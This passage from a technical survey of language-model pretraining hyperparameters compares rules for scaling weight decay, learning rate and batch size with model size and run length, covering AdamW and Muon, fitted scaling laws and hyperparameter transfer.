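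The table applies each rule to the tenfold longer run, starting from η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.15 at 200 billion tokens.

| Rule | η | λ | Window 1/(ηλ), steps | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy both settings | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.15 | 22,000 | 0.02 |
| Wang and Aitchison | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.015 | 220,000 | 0.22 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.050 | 66,000 | 0.07 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.047 | 220,000 | 0.22 |

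Bergsma's and Mlodozeniec's groups end up with almost the same λ, but Mlodozeniec's group cuts the learning rate by a factor of 3.2, while Bergsma's leaves it unchanged.

The two rules give the same τ whenever tokens per parameter stay fixed, because Bergsma's law depends only on that ratio. In the hundredfold scale-up from the first section, the model becomes 3.2 times wider and gets ten times the tokens. With a batch 3.2 times larger and a starting λ of 0.11, Bergsma's recipe gives η = 0.00032 and λ = 0.11 for the large run, and Complete(d)P gives η = 0.00018 and λ = 0.20. The product ηλ is the same in both, apart from rounding. The rules give different values of τ only for overtrained models, which have many more than 20 tokens per parameter. Such models are common because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

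Existing experiments don't settle that case. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a 50-million-parameter model at 33 tokens per parameter and transferred the settings to a 1.3-billion-parameter model at 20. The two rules differ by only about 30% in τ over that change. They swept λ across batch sizes and the learning rate across run lengths.

Independent measurements confirm that λ should fall as training gets longer. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found a best λ of 0.5 to 1.0 in four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the best λ was 0.6 at 20 tokens per parameter, but at 140 it was 0.1, the lowest of the three values tested (0.1, 0.3 and 1.0). At a fixed batch size and learning rate, Bergsma's law would lower λ from 0.6 to about 0.24, and a constant τ would lower it to about 0.09.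 The result is closer to a constant τ, but three values of λ are too few to distinguish the two reliably. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that λ = 0.5 mostly beat 0.1, except in the longest runs, of 16.8 billion tokens.

A third option is to keep λ fixed and lower only η, as Bjorck and colleagues did when they measured the best learning rate for longer runs. A constant τ would then require η to fall as 1/D, while Bergsma's law implies D^(−0.47). The exponents Bjorck and colleagues measured ranged from −0.32 for larger models to −0.70 for the smallest. Wang and Aitchison suspect that the decline was slower than 1/D because lowering η lengthens the window, as a longer run requires, but also unnecessarily shrinks the first updates relative to the initial weights.

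For a run at about 20 tokens per parameter, either rule works. For an overtrained model, lowering λ is clearly right, and the best evidence for lowering η as well is the learning-rate sweeps in the earlier section on run length. Sweeping both settings together at several run lengths would show whether η should also fall, and would be feasible at 100 million parameters.

### Why 0.1 remains the default

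Despite this, most published recipes use λ = 0.1. Han and colleagues list GPT-3, Meta's Llama and OLMo among them, and Apte finds that open recipes for newer models have largely converged on the same value.

Part of the reason is that the usual way of scaling up happens to leave the best λ unchanged. Suppose a developer keeps tokens per parameter fixed, grows the batch as √D, and makes the model wider under µP. When compute rises a hundredfold, √(ND) rises tenfold, the batch grows by a factor of 3.2, and the learning rate falls by a factor of 3.2. These changes cancel in λ ≈ B/(η·√(ND)). If depth grows along with width, η falls more slowly and the best λ drops by about a third.

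The default of 0.1 is also close to the values that Bergsma's law gives for some well-known runs. For the learning rates and batch sizes of the five GPT-3 models in the earlier table, the law gives a λ between about 0.15 and 0.4. These numbers are only indicative, because the models range from 1.7 to 2,400 tokens per parameter, well outside the range of the experiments at both ends. Bergsma and colleagues found that 0.1 is optimal at only one batch size for each setting, and that this batch size changes with tokens per parameter. In the worked example, it is about 1.3 million tokens for the shorter run and 4 million for the longer one.

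Errors in λ also have a modest effect on the loss unless they are large. In the 1-billion-parameter model at 140 tokens per parameter, Han and colleagues got a loss of 2.609 with λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 0.3 increased the loss by 0.012, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss by 0.098. Values below 0.1 made little difference in their smaller models at 20 tokens per parameter. For pretraining loss, a λ that is somewhat too small is therefore safer than one that is too large.

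Small experiments also give developers little reason to look for a better value. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found no significant gain over zero weight decay in runs of 2,000 steps. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, which also used 2,000-step runs, weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%. With a 10,000-step window, as in the first section's example, decay shrinks the weights by less than a fifth in 2,000 steps. That is too little time for decay to matter much, so these results provide almost no evidence about its effect in a run of 100,000 steps.

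### Decay that doesn't depend on the learning rate

The difficulty of keeping ηλ under control disappears if the shrinkage per step is a setting of its own, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula:

θ ← (1 − λ′)·θ − η·u

In this form, λ′ replaces ηλ, so the window is 1/λ′ steps and τ = B/(λ′D). In the worked example, λ = 0.15 corresponds to λ′ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 200-billion-token run. Some papers call this form independent weight decay, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it AdamLH. Chickering and colleagues describe the PyTorch form as coupled, although the "decoupled" in the title of the AdamW paper covers both forms.

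The original form is easier to tune by hand. Loshchilov and Hutter observed that the best η depends strongly on λ but much less on λ′. In Wang and Aitchison's account, this is because λ′ alone sets the window, so η mainly controls the size of the early updates relative to the initial weights.

The original form is also easier to combine with µP. Under µP, a model eight times wider has a hidden learning rate eight times lower, so the PyTorch form with a fixed λ makes the window eight times longer. The original form keeps the window the same. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* tested models up to 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and found good learning-rate transfer only with the original form. Runs without decay fell between the two forms. Chickering and colleagues also conclude from theory that λ′ should stay constant as models grow, so the PyTorch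 λ must change. If λ is too large, decay dominates the update and the weights shrink toward zero without learning from the data.

In Lingle's experiments with the original form, the best pair of η and λ′ seemed to carry over between model sizes. With λ′ fixed at 0.001, the best η did not, possibly because the larger models trained unstably. This failure may reflect an extreme setting, since λ′ = 0.001 gives a window of 1,000 steps, which is less than 1% of Lingle's 125,000-step runs and far shorter than Bergsma's law recommends.

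Keeping λ′ fixed is a rule for changes in model size only. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* points out that a fixed λ′ conflicts with a constant τ when the number of steps grows with the model, as it usually does in compute-optimal training. With ten times the steps and the same λ′, the window's share of the run falls to a tenth of what it was. As the first section noted, the original form also needs a larger correction when the batch size changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suspect this is one reason the PyTorch form is more popular.

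### Changing the decay during a run

All of these rules keep λ constant throughout training. In the PyTorch form, the decay per step and the update both shrink with the learning rate, so their balance doesn't change. If the weights stopped moving, they would be at a point where u = −λθ, which is generally not a minimum of the loss. Apte proposes also multiplying the decay by η/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate, so that it shrinks faster than the updates. Defazio had earlier suggested the same change for a different reason.

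Apte tested it with Muon, an optimizer that many recent models use for their weight matrices, on mixture-of-experts models trained on about 600 tokens per active parameter. In the largest model, which had 932 million total parameters, it lowered the final loss from 2.675 to 2.630 and matched the standard version after 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. Thinking Machines Lab trained its frontier-scale model Inkling with a similar rule and reported that the size of the model's weights stayed stable across run lengths.

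However, both of Apte's versions used λ = 0.1, which may have been too strong for runs this long. At the peak learning rate, the window was about 2,000 steps, or 0.6% of the run. Bergsma's law, fitted to AdamW rather than Muon, would give about 3.6%. A smaller constant λ might therefore have achieved some of the 30% saving, but Apte's experiment didn't test this.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

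The λ that gives the lowest pretraining loss may not give the best model after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on twelve tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. On the reasoning tasks, the best pretraining λ was 1.0 for all four models trained at 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the one trained at 140. In four of these five cases, it was higher than the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss. At 140 tokens per parameter, pretraining with λ = 0.3 or 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 but noticeably better results after fine-tuning.

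Han and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that stronger decay makes the model's internal representations easier for simple classifiers to separate. They also caution that the lower pretraining loss may matter more for very large or heavily overtrained models. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and their longest run used 140 tokens per parameter, so the size of this tradeoff for frontier models is unknown. A developer who lowers λ for a long run should compare a few values both before and after fine-tuning.

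## Predicting the settings of one large run

The rules so far adjust one setting at a time. A developer about to start one large run needs a learning rate, a batch size and a weight decay together, and can't afford a sweep at that size. The first section described two strategies for this, which researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, call fitting and transfer. Fitting uses a law that predicts the settings directly from the model size N and token count D. Transfer rescales settings that worked on a small model.

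### Four fitted laws

Four groups have published laws that give the best learning rate and batch size together. DeepSeek's 2024 law depends only on compute C. Porian and colleagues fitted theirs to N alone, because every run in their sweep used 20 tokens per parameter. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), Li, Zheng and colleagues varied N and D separately and named the result Step Law. Ajroldi and colleagues also varied N and D separately in their 2026 work for the OpenEuroLLM project.

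| Law | Best learning rate | Best batch size, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.319 · C^−0.125 | 0.292 · C^0.327 |
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7 · N^−0.36 | 0.758 · N^0.703 |
| Step Law | 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307 | 0.58 · D^0.571 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.371 · N^−0.417 · D^0.086 | 0.406 · N^0.145 · D^0.460 |

The batch-size formulas are easy to misuse because they use different units. Step Law gives the batch size in tokens. Porian and colleagues count sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes their constant 0.00037, and the OpenEuroLLM constant of 0.000099 is for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The OpenEuroLLM report prints these formulas side by side without converting them. Reading Step Law's result as a number of sequences makes the batch thousands of times too large.

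Step Law is based on by far the most compute. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million GPU-hours. The models used to fit the law had 60 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. For each pair of model size N and training tokens D, Li and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00069 to 0.0078, increasing by a factor of √2 each time, and batches from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens, doubling each time. They then fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the best settings. They write in one sentence that the best learning rate rises with model size, but in their fitted formula, which is the version they tested, it falls steeply, with an exponent of −0.713.

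None of the four laws covers weight decay. Li and colleagues kept λ at 0.1, and Porian and colleagues fixed the shrinkage per step at 0.0001.

### Four answers for the same run

The example model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, which is about 59 tokens per parameter and 10²¹ operations. The last column gives the recommended λ for each pair of settings, calculated from Bergsma and colleagues' weight decay law.

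| Law | Learning rate | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 million | 43,000 | 0.10 |
| Step Law | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 million | 90,000 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 million | 46,000 | 0.23 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 million | 99,000 | 0.17 |

The learning rates span a factor of almost four, and differences in batch size don't explain the spread. The laws from Porian and colleagues and from DeepSeek give nearly the same batch size, but their learning rates differ by a factor of 2.3. Step Law and OpenEuroLLM also give nearly the same batch size, and their learning rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

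Much of the gap between Step Law and OpenEuroLLM probably comes from the schedule. Step Law's runs used a cosine decay, while OpenEuroLLM's used warmup-stable-decay, holding the rate constant until the last fifth of the run. The best peak rate for warmup-stable-decay is about half the best peak for a cosine (see the section on schedules). Halving Step Law's rate brings it within 20% of OpenEuroLLM's.

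The gap between DeepSeek's result and that of Porian and colleagues is harder to explain. Porian and colleagues suspect a difference in weight decay, but the final learning rate may matter too. Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the learning rate decaying either to a fixed 0.00001 or to a tenth of its peak. Decaying to a tenth made lower peaks look best, because a high peak then leaves the rate too high at the end. They argue that this kind of decay lowered the learning rates in most earlier laws, including DeepSeek's.

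Step Law's grid may have biased its learning rates upward. The lowest rate on the grid was 0.00069, well above the OpenEuroLLM prediction for this run. In a test of model shapes, this lowest rate was the best for two of the widest models, so their true optimum may be lower.

The same test shows that the best learning rate falls as models get wider, which the laws leave out. Li and colleagues tuned 16 models of about 400 million parameters with different widths and depths. The best learning rate averaged about 0.0015 at width 1,280 and 0.0009 at width 2,048, so it fell by a factor of 1.7 when width grew by a factor of 1.6. This is close to µP's rule that the hidden learning rate should shrink in inverse proportion to width, although Li and colleagues concluded that shape makes little difference.

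For the OpenEuroLLM run, the formula gives a batch size of 248 sequences, or 1.0 million tokens, but Ajroldi and colleagues write that their law gives about 1.6 million. Rounding in the printed constants could shift the result by only about 3%, so it can't explain the difference.

### Where the laws agree

The laws look much more alike in how they change the settings as a run grows than in the values they start from. The table shows the factor by which each law multiplies each setting.

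| Law | Learning rate, 10× tokens | Learning rate, 10× parameters | Learning rate, 10× both | Batch, 10× both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| Porian and colleagues | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 5.0 |
| Step Law | 2.0 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 4.0 |

When tokens and parameters both grow tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold and the learning rate falls by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 under all four laws. With D = 20N, the learning rate's exponent on compute is −0.13 for DeepSeek, −0.17 for OpenEuroLLM, −0.18 for Porian and colleagues and −0.20 for Step Law. The batch size exponents are even closer, from 0.29 to 0.35. The four groups used different data, architectures and schedules but found nearly the same exponents, so these probably hold for most AdamW training at these sizes.

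The starting level, however, depends on the schedule, the weight decay and the shape of the model. It is therefore sensible to run one sweep on a small model in one's own setup and take only the slope from the literature. The four slopes then give learning rates within about 20% of a middle value over a hundredfold increase in compute, but the rates differ by up to a factor of two over a ten-thousandfold increase.

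The laws also disagree when the number of tokens per parameter changes. Training the same model on ten times as many tokens doubles the learning rate under Step Law but cuts it by a quarter under DeepSeek's law.

### Tests on runs outside the fit

Porian and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 108 million parameters, then tested it on a 901-million-parameter model trained on 14 billion tokens. The law gave a learning rate of 0.0024 and a batch size of 640 sequences, and this combination had a lower loss than the 12 others they tried.

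| Learning rate at 640 sequences | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2.962 |
| 0.0012 | 2.947 |
| 0.0024 (prescribed) | 2.943 |
| 0.0048 | 2.964 |
| 0.0096 | 2.991 |

Halving the learning rate raised the loss by 0.004, about twice the sampling error, while doubling it raised the loss by 0.021. When two laws predict different rates, the lower one is therefore usually safer.

Li and colleagues held out the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, then trained 120 models at that scale to find the best settings. Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best, compared with 0.37% for Porian and colleagues' law and 0.93% for DeepSeek's. At a loss of about 2, these gaps are roughly 0.002, 0.007 and 0.02. Step Law's error is smaller than the variation between random seeds that Ajroldi and colleagues measured on a small model. But the test used the same architecture and schedule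 as the runs behind Step Law's constants, which gave it a large advantage, so the result mostly shows how far off a constant borrowed from another group can be. Li and colleagues also varied the training data, up to a mixture that was 57% code, and Step Law's settings stayed within 0.25% of the best loss.

Ajroldi and colleagues tested their law on a 1.7-billion-parameter model at several token budgets. The predicted learning rates differed from the best values on the grid by 37% on average, and the predicted batch sizes by 22%. Compared with the minimum of a smooth surface fitted to the same losses, the errors were 28% and 10%. These errors are small, since neighboring values on the grid are a factor of two apart. But the test model was only 1.7 times larger than the largest one in the fit.

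Shuai and colleagues tested their batch law on a larger model, with 6.8 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The law, in which the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens D as D^0.264, predicted a batch of about 3 million tokens. The run with that batch averaged 59.5% on five benchmarks, against 59.1% with GPT-3's batch of 2 million and 58.8% with 0.25 million. The order is as predicted, but these are single runs and the gaps are under a point. The run with the largest batch also had a 50% higher learning rate, and its loss spiked near the end. The scores mostly suggest that performance is flat over a wide range of batch sizes.

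The blog post *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, by lucaslingle, fits laws to 1,456 models of 46 to 872 million parameters, each trained on 128 million to about 1 billion tokens. For a model with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the fitted law predicted a best learning rate of about 0.0004. lucaslingle tested rates from 0.00012 to 0.00098 with a batch of about 0.5 million tokens, and at every rate except the lowest, the loss began to climb partway through training. The best rate was therefore about 0.0001 or less, and the prediction was too high by a factor of about four. An earlier attempt, with different data and a different form of weight decay, had missed by about the same factor.

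The target run used 100 times as many tokens as the longest run in the fit and about 500 times the compute. Nearly all the small runs also had far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. The way the large runs failed also matters, because if the loss turns upward only after long training, a law fitted to short runs can't predict that limit. Porian and colleagues' successful test covered an increase of about 50 times in compute, and Ajroldi and colleagues say only that small-scale laws can extrapolate over roughly one order of magnitude.

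### Why the best rate can rise or fall with more data

In the OpenEuroLLM data, the best learning rate falls as D^−0.24 at a fixed batch size. It rises slightly, as D^0.09, when the batch size is also tuned, because longer runs favor larger batches.

The chain rule shows how the exponents combine. At a fixed D, the best rate grows as B^0.80, and the best batch grows as D^0.46. The total effect of D is therefore

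−0.24 + 0.80 × 0.46 = +0.13

The direct fit gave +0.09, which is close agreement for two separate regressions on noisy data. The same calculation for model size gives −0.53 + 0.80 × 0.145 = −0.41, which nearly matches the −0.417 in the joint law.

Whether the best learning rate rises or falls depends on how strongly it responds to batch size. With OpenEuroLLM's other numbers, the effects of batch size and run length cancel when the exponent on B is 0.52, just above the 0.5 of the square-root rule. With the same batch growth, the square-root rules from Mlodozeniec and colleagues for both batch size and run length give a total exponent of 0.5 × 0.46 − 0.5 = −0.27, so the best rate falls.

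Theory also predicts a falling learning rate. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the bound from the section on batch size, in which the best batch grows as √D. At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate is proportional to √(B/D), so with both tuned, the rate falls as D^(−1/4). If the developer also lengthens Adam's gradient averaging for longer runs, the best rate becomes proportional to B/D^(3/4). The rate then rises only if the batch grows faster than D^(3/4), which is faster than under any of the four laws.

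A small experiment fits OpenEuroLLM's stronger effect of batch size on learning rate better than it fits square-root scaling. For a 160-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens, the best learning rates were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 at batch sizes of 32, 128 and 512. The best rate rose tenfold as the batch size grew 16-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.83. However, the learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart, so the results don't rule out an exponent of 0.5.

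Step Law is the hardest to reconcile with the other measurements. Its learning rate grows as D^0.307 and its batch size as D^0.571. If the best learning rate at a fixed batch size falls as D^−0.24, the rate would have to grow as batch size to the power 0.96. With Bjorck and colleagues' exponent of −0.32, that power would have to be 1.1. Shuai and colleagues measured powers of 0.75 to 1, but only on one model with 350 million parameters.

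This matters most to developers whose hardware fixes the batch size. If such a developer goes from 100 billion to 1 trillion training tokens, the OpenEuroLLM measurements at a fixed batch size imply multiplying the learning rate by 0.58. The same project's joint law gives 1.2 and Step Law gives 2.0, because both assume that the batch grows too. Either law would therefore set the rate two to three and a half times too high, and a rate that is too high adds more loss than one that is too low.

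The theory also explains why studies disagree so much about how fast the batch should grow. Shulgin and colleagues show that the bound falls equally fast if the batch grows as D to any power up to 1/2, provided the developer retunes the learning rate and gradient averaging. Measured exponents for the best batch range from 0.33 to 0.82, as one might expect when the optimum is this flat.

### Moving settings up from a small model

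The transfer strategy needs only rules for rescaling the best settings, not a law for the settings themselves. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran its most ambitious test using Complete(d)P, whose rules for width, depth, batch size and run length appear in earlier sections.

They did all their tuning on a four-layer model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens. The first search tried 2,048 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, ε and Adam's two averaging constants, using one value of each for the whole network. The second search gave each type of weight its own values and added initialization scales and multipliers for the blocks, for 79 settings in total.

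Random search works badly with so many settings. The learning rate above which training diverges can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of the network, so most random combinations fail unless the search range is so narrow that it may exclude the best values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead searched near the best combination found so far, multiplying each setting by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, and narrowed that range whenever 100 trials brought no improvement. The search used 6,730 GPU-hours, and 99% of the gain over the single-value settings came in the first 3,168 GPU-hours.

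At the small size, the best single-value settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned ones. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then moved both sets, without further tuning, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens. The separately tuned settings still reached the same loss with a 27% speed-up. The paper's opening figure gives a 1.32-fold speed-up at about 600 times the compute for what seems to be the same comparison. The compute ratio calculated from the parameter and token counts in the text is 420, which is easier to check.

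They also trained a pair of 7.2-billion-parameter models on 143 billion tokens, using about 13,000 times the compute of the small run. The separately tuned settings again gave better benchmark results.

The gain shrank from 2.3 times to about 1.3 times. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether this is because the transfer rules are imperfect or because large models have less to gain. A 50-million-parameter model is also slightly too small for the best transfer, as an earlier section described, so a search at 136 million parameters might have preserved more of the benefit. A bigger limitation is that both sets of settings came from the small model, and nobody swept the learning rate at 1.3 billion parameters. The comparison shows that separate tuning still helped at that size, but the best settings could be different.

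For a run with 10 times the parameters, 10 times the tokens and 4 times the batch size, Complete(d)P lowers the hidden learning rate by a factor of 5 and the embedding rate by a factor of only 1.6, if all the extra parameters go into width. The fitted laws lower a single rate by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. This is roughly what one would expect if the best single rate is a compromise between parts of the network that need different corrections. It also suggests that the compromise gets worse as models grow, which is an argument for hyperparameter transfer at large scale.

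### What developers have used

The settings of well-known models show how well the laws extrapolate far beyond their range. The table compares the peak learning rates of five runs from earlier sections with each law's prediction, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Model | Tokens | Used | DeepSeek | Porian and colleagues | Step Law | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 billion | 1.2 | 5.5 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
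| Llama, 7 billion | 1 trillion | 3.0 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The developers nearly always used a lower rate than the laws recommend. They may have been cautious, since a run that diverges wastes far more than one whose rate is somewhat low. Or the laws may recommend too high a rate at large scale, as in the failed test at 4.7 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's law comes closest overall to the rates used, but this is weak evidence for it, because the developers mostly followed rules of thumb and did not sweep the learning rate at full size.

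The batch sizes differ even more, and here the laws that depend mainly on D do much better.

| Model | Used (million tokens) | DeepSeek | Porian and colleagues | Step Law | OpenEuroLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 2 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 1.5 to 3 | 17 | 32 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.2 | 14 | 61 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 3 to 6 | 17 | 84 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

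Porian and colleagues' law assumes 20 tokens per parameter, but GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on fewer than two. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a batch of 84 million tokens would leave it only about 3,600 steps. DeepSeek's law has a milder form of the same weakness because its only input is total compute. Neither law suits a run whose ratio of tokens to parameters is far from the ratio used to fit it.

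Weight decay needs no table, since GPT-3 and Llama both used the usual 0.1.

For Llama, OpenEuroLLM's law gives a learning rate of 0.00032, almost exactly the 0.0003 that Meta used, but Bjorck and colleagues' extrapolation from their own Llama runs gives 0.000115. Batch size doesn't explain the difference, since Bjorck and colleagues used batches of 4 million tokens and the OpenEuroLLM law gives 3.6 million. A sweep at 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would show which prediction is closer to the best learning rate, but each run would take about 4 × 10²² operations, roughly 40 times the compute of the 1.7-billion-parameter example.

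## Whether the rules hold for other optimizers and architectures

Almost all the evidence so far comes from training dense transformers, in which every token passes through every weight, with AdamW. Many large models of 2025 and 2026 instead have hidden weights trained with Muon, mixture-of-experts layers, or both. The Kimi team, for instance, trained a trillion-parameter model with Muon.

### Muon's update

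AdamW adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradients. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. One can split a gradient matrix G into a sum of directions, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input, produces one pattern in its output, and has a strength. In symbols, G = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input patterns, U the output patterns and Σ the strengths. An ordinary gradient step moves furthest along the strongest directions. Muon sets every strength to 1 before it takes the step:

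W ← W − η·UVᵀ

A direction with strength 100 and one with strength 1 therefore get the same change. Finding U and V exactly is slow for large matrices, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five. Muon applies this to a running sum of gradients instead of a single gradient. AdamW normally still updates the embeddings, output layer, biases and normalization gains.

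### Learning rate and model size

Muon changes the width rule because it sets all the singular values of its update to about 1 before multiplying by the learning rate η. Suppose a hidden layer of width n receives n inputs of size about 1, so the input vector has length about √n. The update then changes the output vector by at most about η√n, which is about η for each of the n outputs, whatever the width. Under AdamW, every weight moves by about η and the n changes add up, so µP divides the rate by n. Muon's individual weight changes already shrink as layers widen, so its hidden learning rate should stay constant.

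For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* derives a learning rate proportional to √(d_out/d_in), which is constant for hidden layers. This result depends on how the software defines the update. A common convention multiplies Muon's update by about 0.2·√n so that a typical weight moves as far as it would under AdamW. The learning rate then has to be scaled by 1/√n to compensate.

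| Optimizer | Rule for the hidden learning rate | Rate for a model 8 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1/n | 0.125× |
| Muon | constant | 1× |
| Muon with AdamW-sized updates | 1/√n | 0.35× |

The same study compared these rules on three-layer models of width 128 to 4,096. The constant rate transferred well. Applying AdamW's 1/n rule to Muon made the rate too low, and with AdamW-sized updates, neither a constant rate nor a 1/n rate transferred. The best learning rates for Muon and AdamW can still differ when their updates are the same size. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) used AdamW-sized updates and found best rates for Muon of 0.005 on a 120-million-parameter dense model and 0.004 on a 500-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, both higher than the best rates for AdamW.

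These width tests used short runs of 100 million tokens. Muon's best learning rate does change when models grow and train on 20 tokens per parameter. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* measured the best rate for several optimizers, always with batches of 65,536 tokens. It swept the learning rate on models of up to 664 million parameters and fitted a·(b + P)^−d to the five best rates at each size, where P is the parameter count without embeddings. Larger models, up to 2.6 billion parameters, used the fitted rule without a sweep. The Muon runs used AdamW-sized updates. ADANA, the optimizer the paper introduces, is a variant of AdamW whose averaging windows lengthen during the run.

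| Optimizer | Measured exponent on P | Fall in best rate for 10 times the parameters | Exponent expected from width and run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | −0.52 | 3.3× | −0.59 |
| Muon | −0.42 | 2.6× | −0.43 |
| ADANA | −0.62 | 4.2× | no rule available |

The last column combines two rules from elsewhere, the width rules in the previous table and a run-length exponent of −0.32. In the larger models of this series, width grows as P^0.33 and the token count as about P^0.83, because the embeddings grow more slowly than the rest. Width therefore contributes −0.33 for AdamW and −0.16 for Muon, and run length contributes another −0.26 for both. The agreement is good, particularly for Muon, but it is partly luck, because the calculation ignores depth, which triples over the same range, and the sweeps stopped well short of the largest models.

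Small studies of Muon can easily miss this drift. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model size because rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 gave no meaningful difference in loss at 160 million parameters. That result shows a flat optimum at one size, but doesn't test whether the same learning rate works at other sizes.

Not every optimizer that works on whole matrices behaves as well as Muon. Others of this kind include Shampoo, SOAP and AdaMuon, which applies Adam's rescaling on top of Muon's. When an optimizer equalizes the directions of an update and then rescales the update to a fixed average size per weight, the best learning rate rises with width even under µP. µP assumes that an update has only a few important directions, but these updates spread over more directions as training goes on, so each direction gets a smaller share. Splitting the matrices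 into fixed-size blocks largely solved the problem.

The best number of tokens per parameter may also depend on the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer* puts it at 9.6 for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon, and attributes the difference to a faster optimizer reaching diminishing returns from extra data sooner. The size of the gap is uncertain, because across three compute budgets AdamW's best ratio fell from 13.3 to 8.8 while Muon's rose from 6.6 to 7.3.

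### Weight decay under Muon

In PyTorch's AdamW, the decay per step is ηλ, so it falls with width when µP lowers the learning rate η. Muon's learning rate does not fall with width, so its decay per step stays constant if λ does. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, a decay per step proportional to 1/n, where n is width, was close to the best for AdamW, Muon and the other optimizers tested. To get this scaling with Muon, the developer has to lower λ explicitly as width grows.

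Scaling Muon's learning rate and weight decay by AdamW's rules removes most of its advantage. With a constant hidden-layer learning rate and weight decay falling as 1/n, Muon reached a given loss with about 1.4 times less compute than AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When both were scaled as 1/n, as is usual for AdamW, the advantage at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1 times. Some earlier comparisons found that Muon's lead shrinks as models grow, and poor scaling rules may explain part of that.

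Another test uses the AdamW timescale, which is the share of the run over which the weights average their updates. The table lists this share for the best weight decay in two Muon sweeps and one AdamW sweep, next to the share predicted by the law that Bergsma and colleagues fitted to AdamW.

| Model | Optimizer | Tokens per parameter | Best decay per step | Averaging window, share of run | Share from Bergsma's law |
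|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | AdamW | 20 | 0.00020 | 17% | 22% |
| 190 million | Muon | 20 | 0.00032 | 11% | 22% |
| 208 million | Muon | 50 | 0.00100 | 20% | 14% |

Both Muon results are within a factor of two of the law's predictions, on grids with steps of up to a factor of two, so the law is a reasonable starting point. When tokens per parameter varied at a fixed compute budget, the best decay per step stayed constant for both Muon and AdamW, as the law predicts.

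Increasing model size is a harder test. From 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter, width grew by a factor of 3 and tokens by a factor of 7.4. Keeping the window share constant would require dividing the decay per step by 7.4, but the 1/n rule divides it by only 3, so the share falls from 11% to about 4%. Halving the decay of the larger models gave no improvement beyond the noise, which was 0.1% of the loss. Distinguishing the two rules clearly would require a much larger range of model sizes.

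### Muon with weights of fixed size

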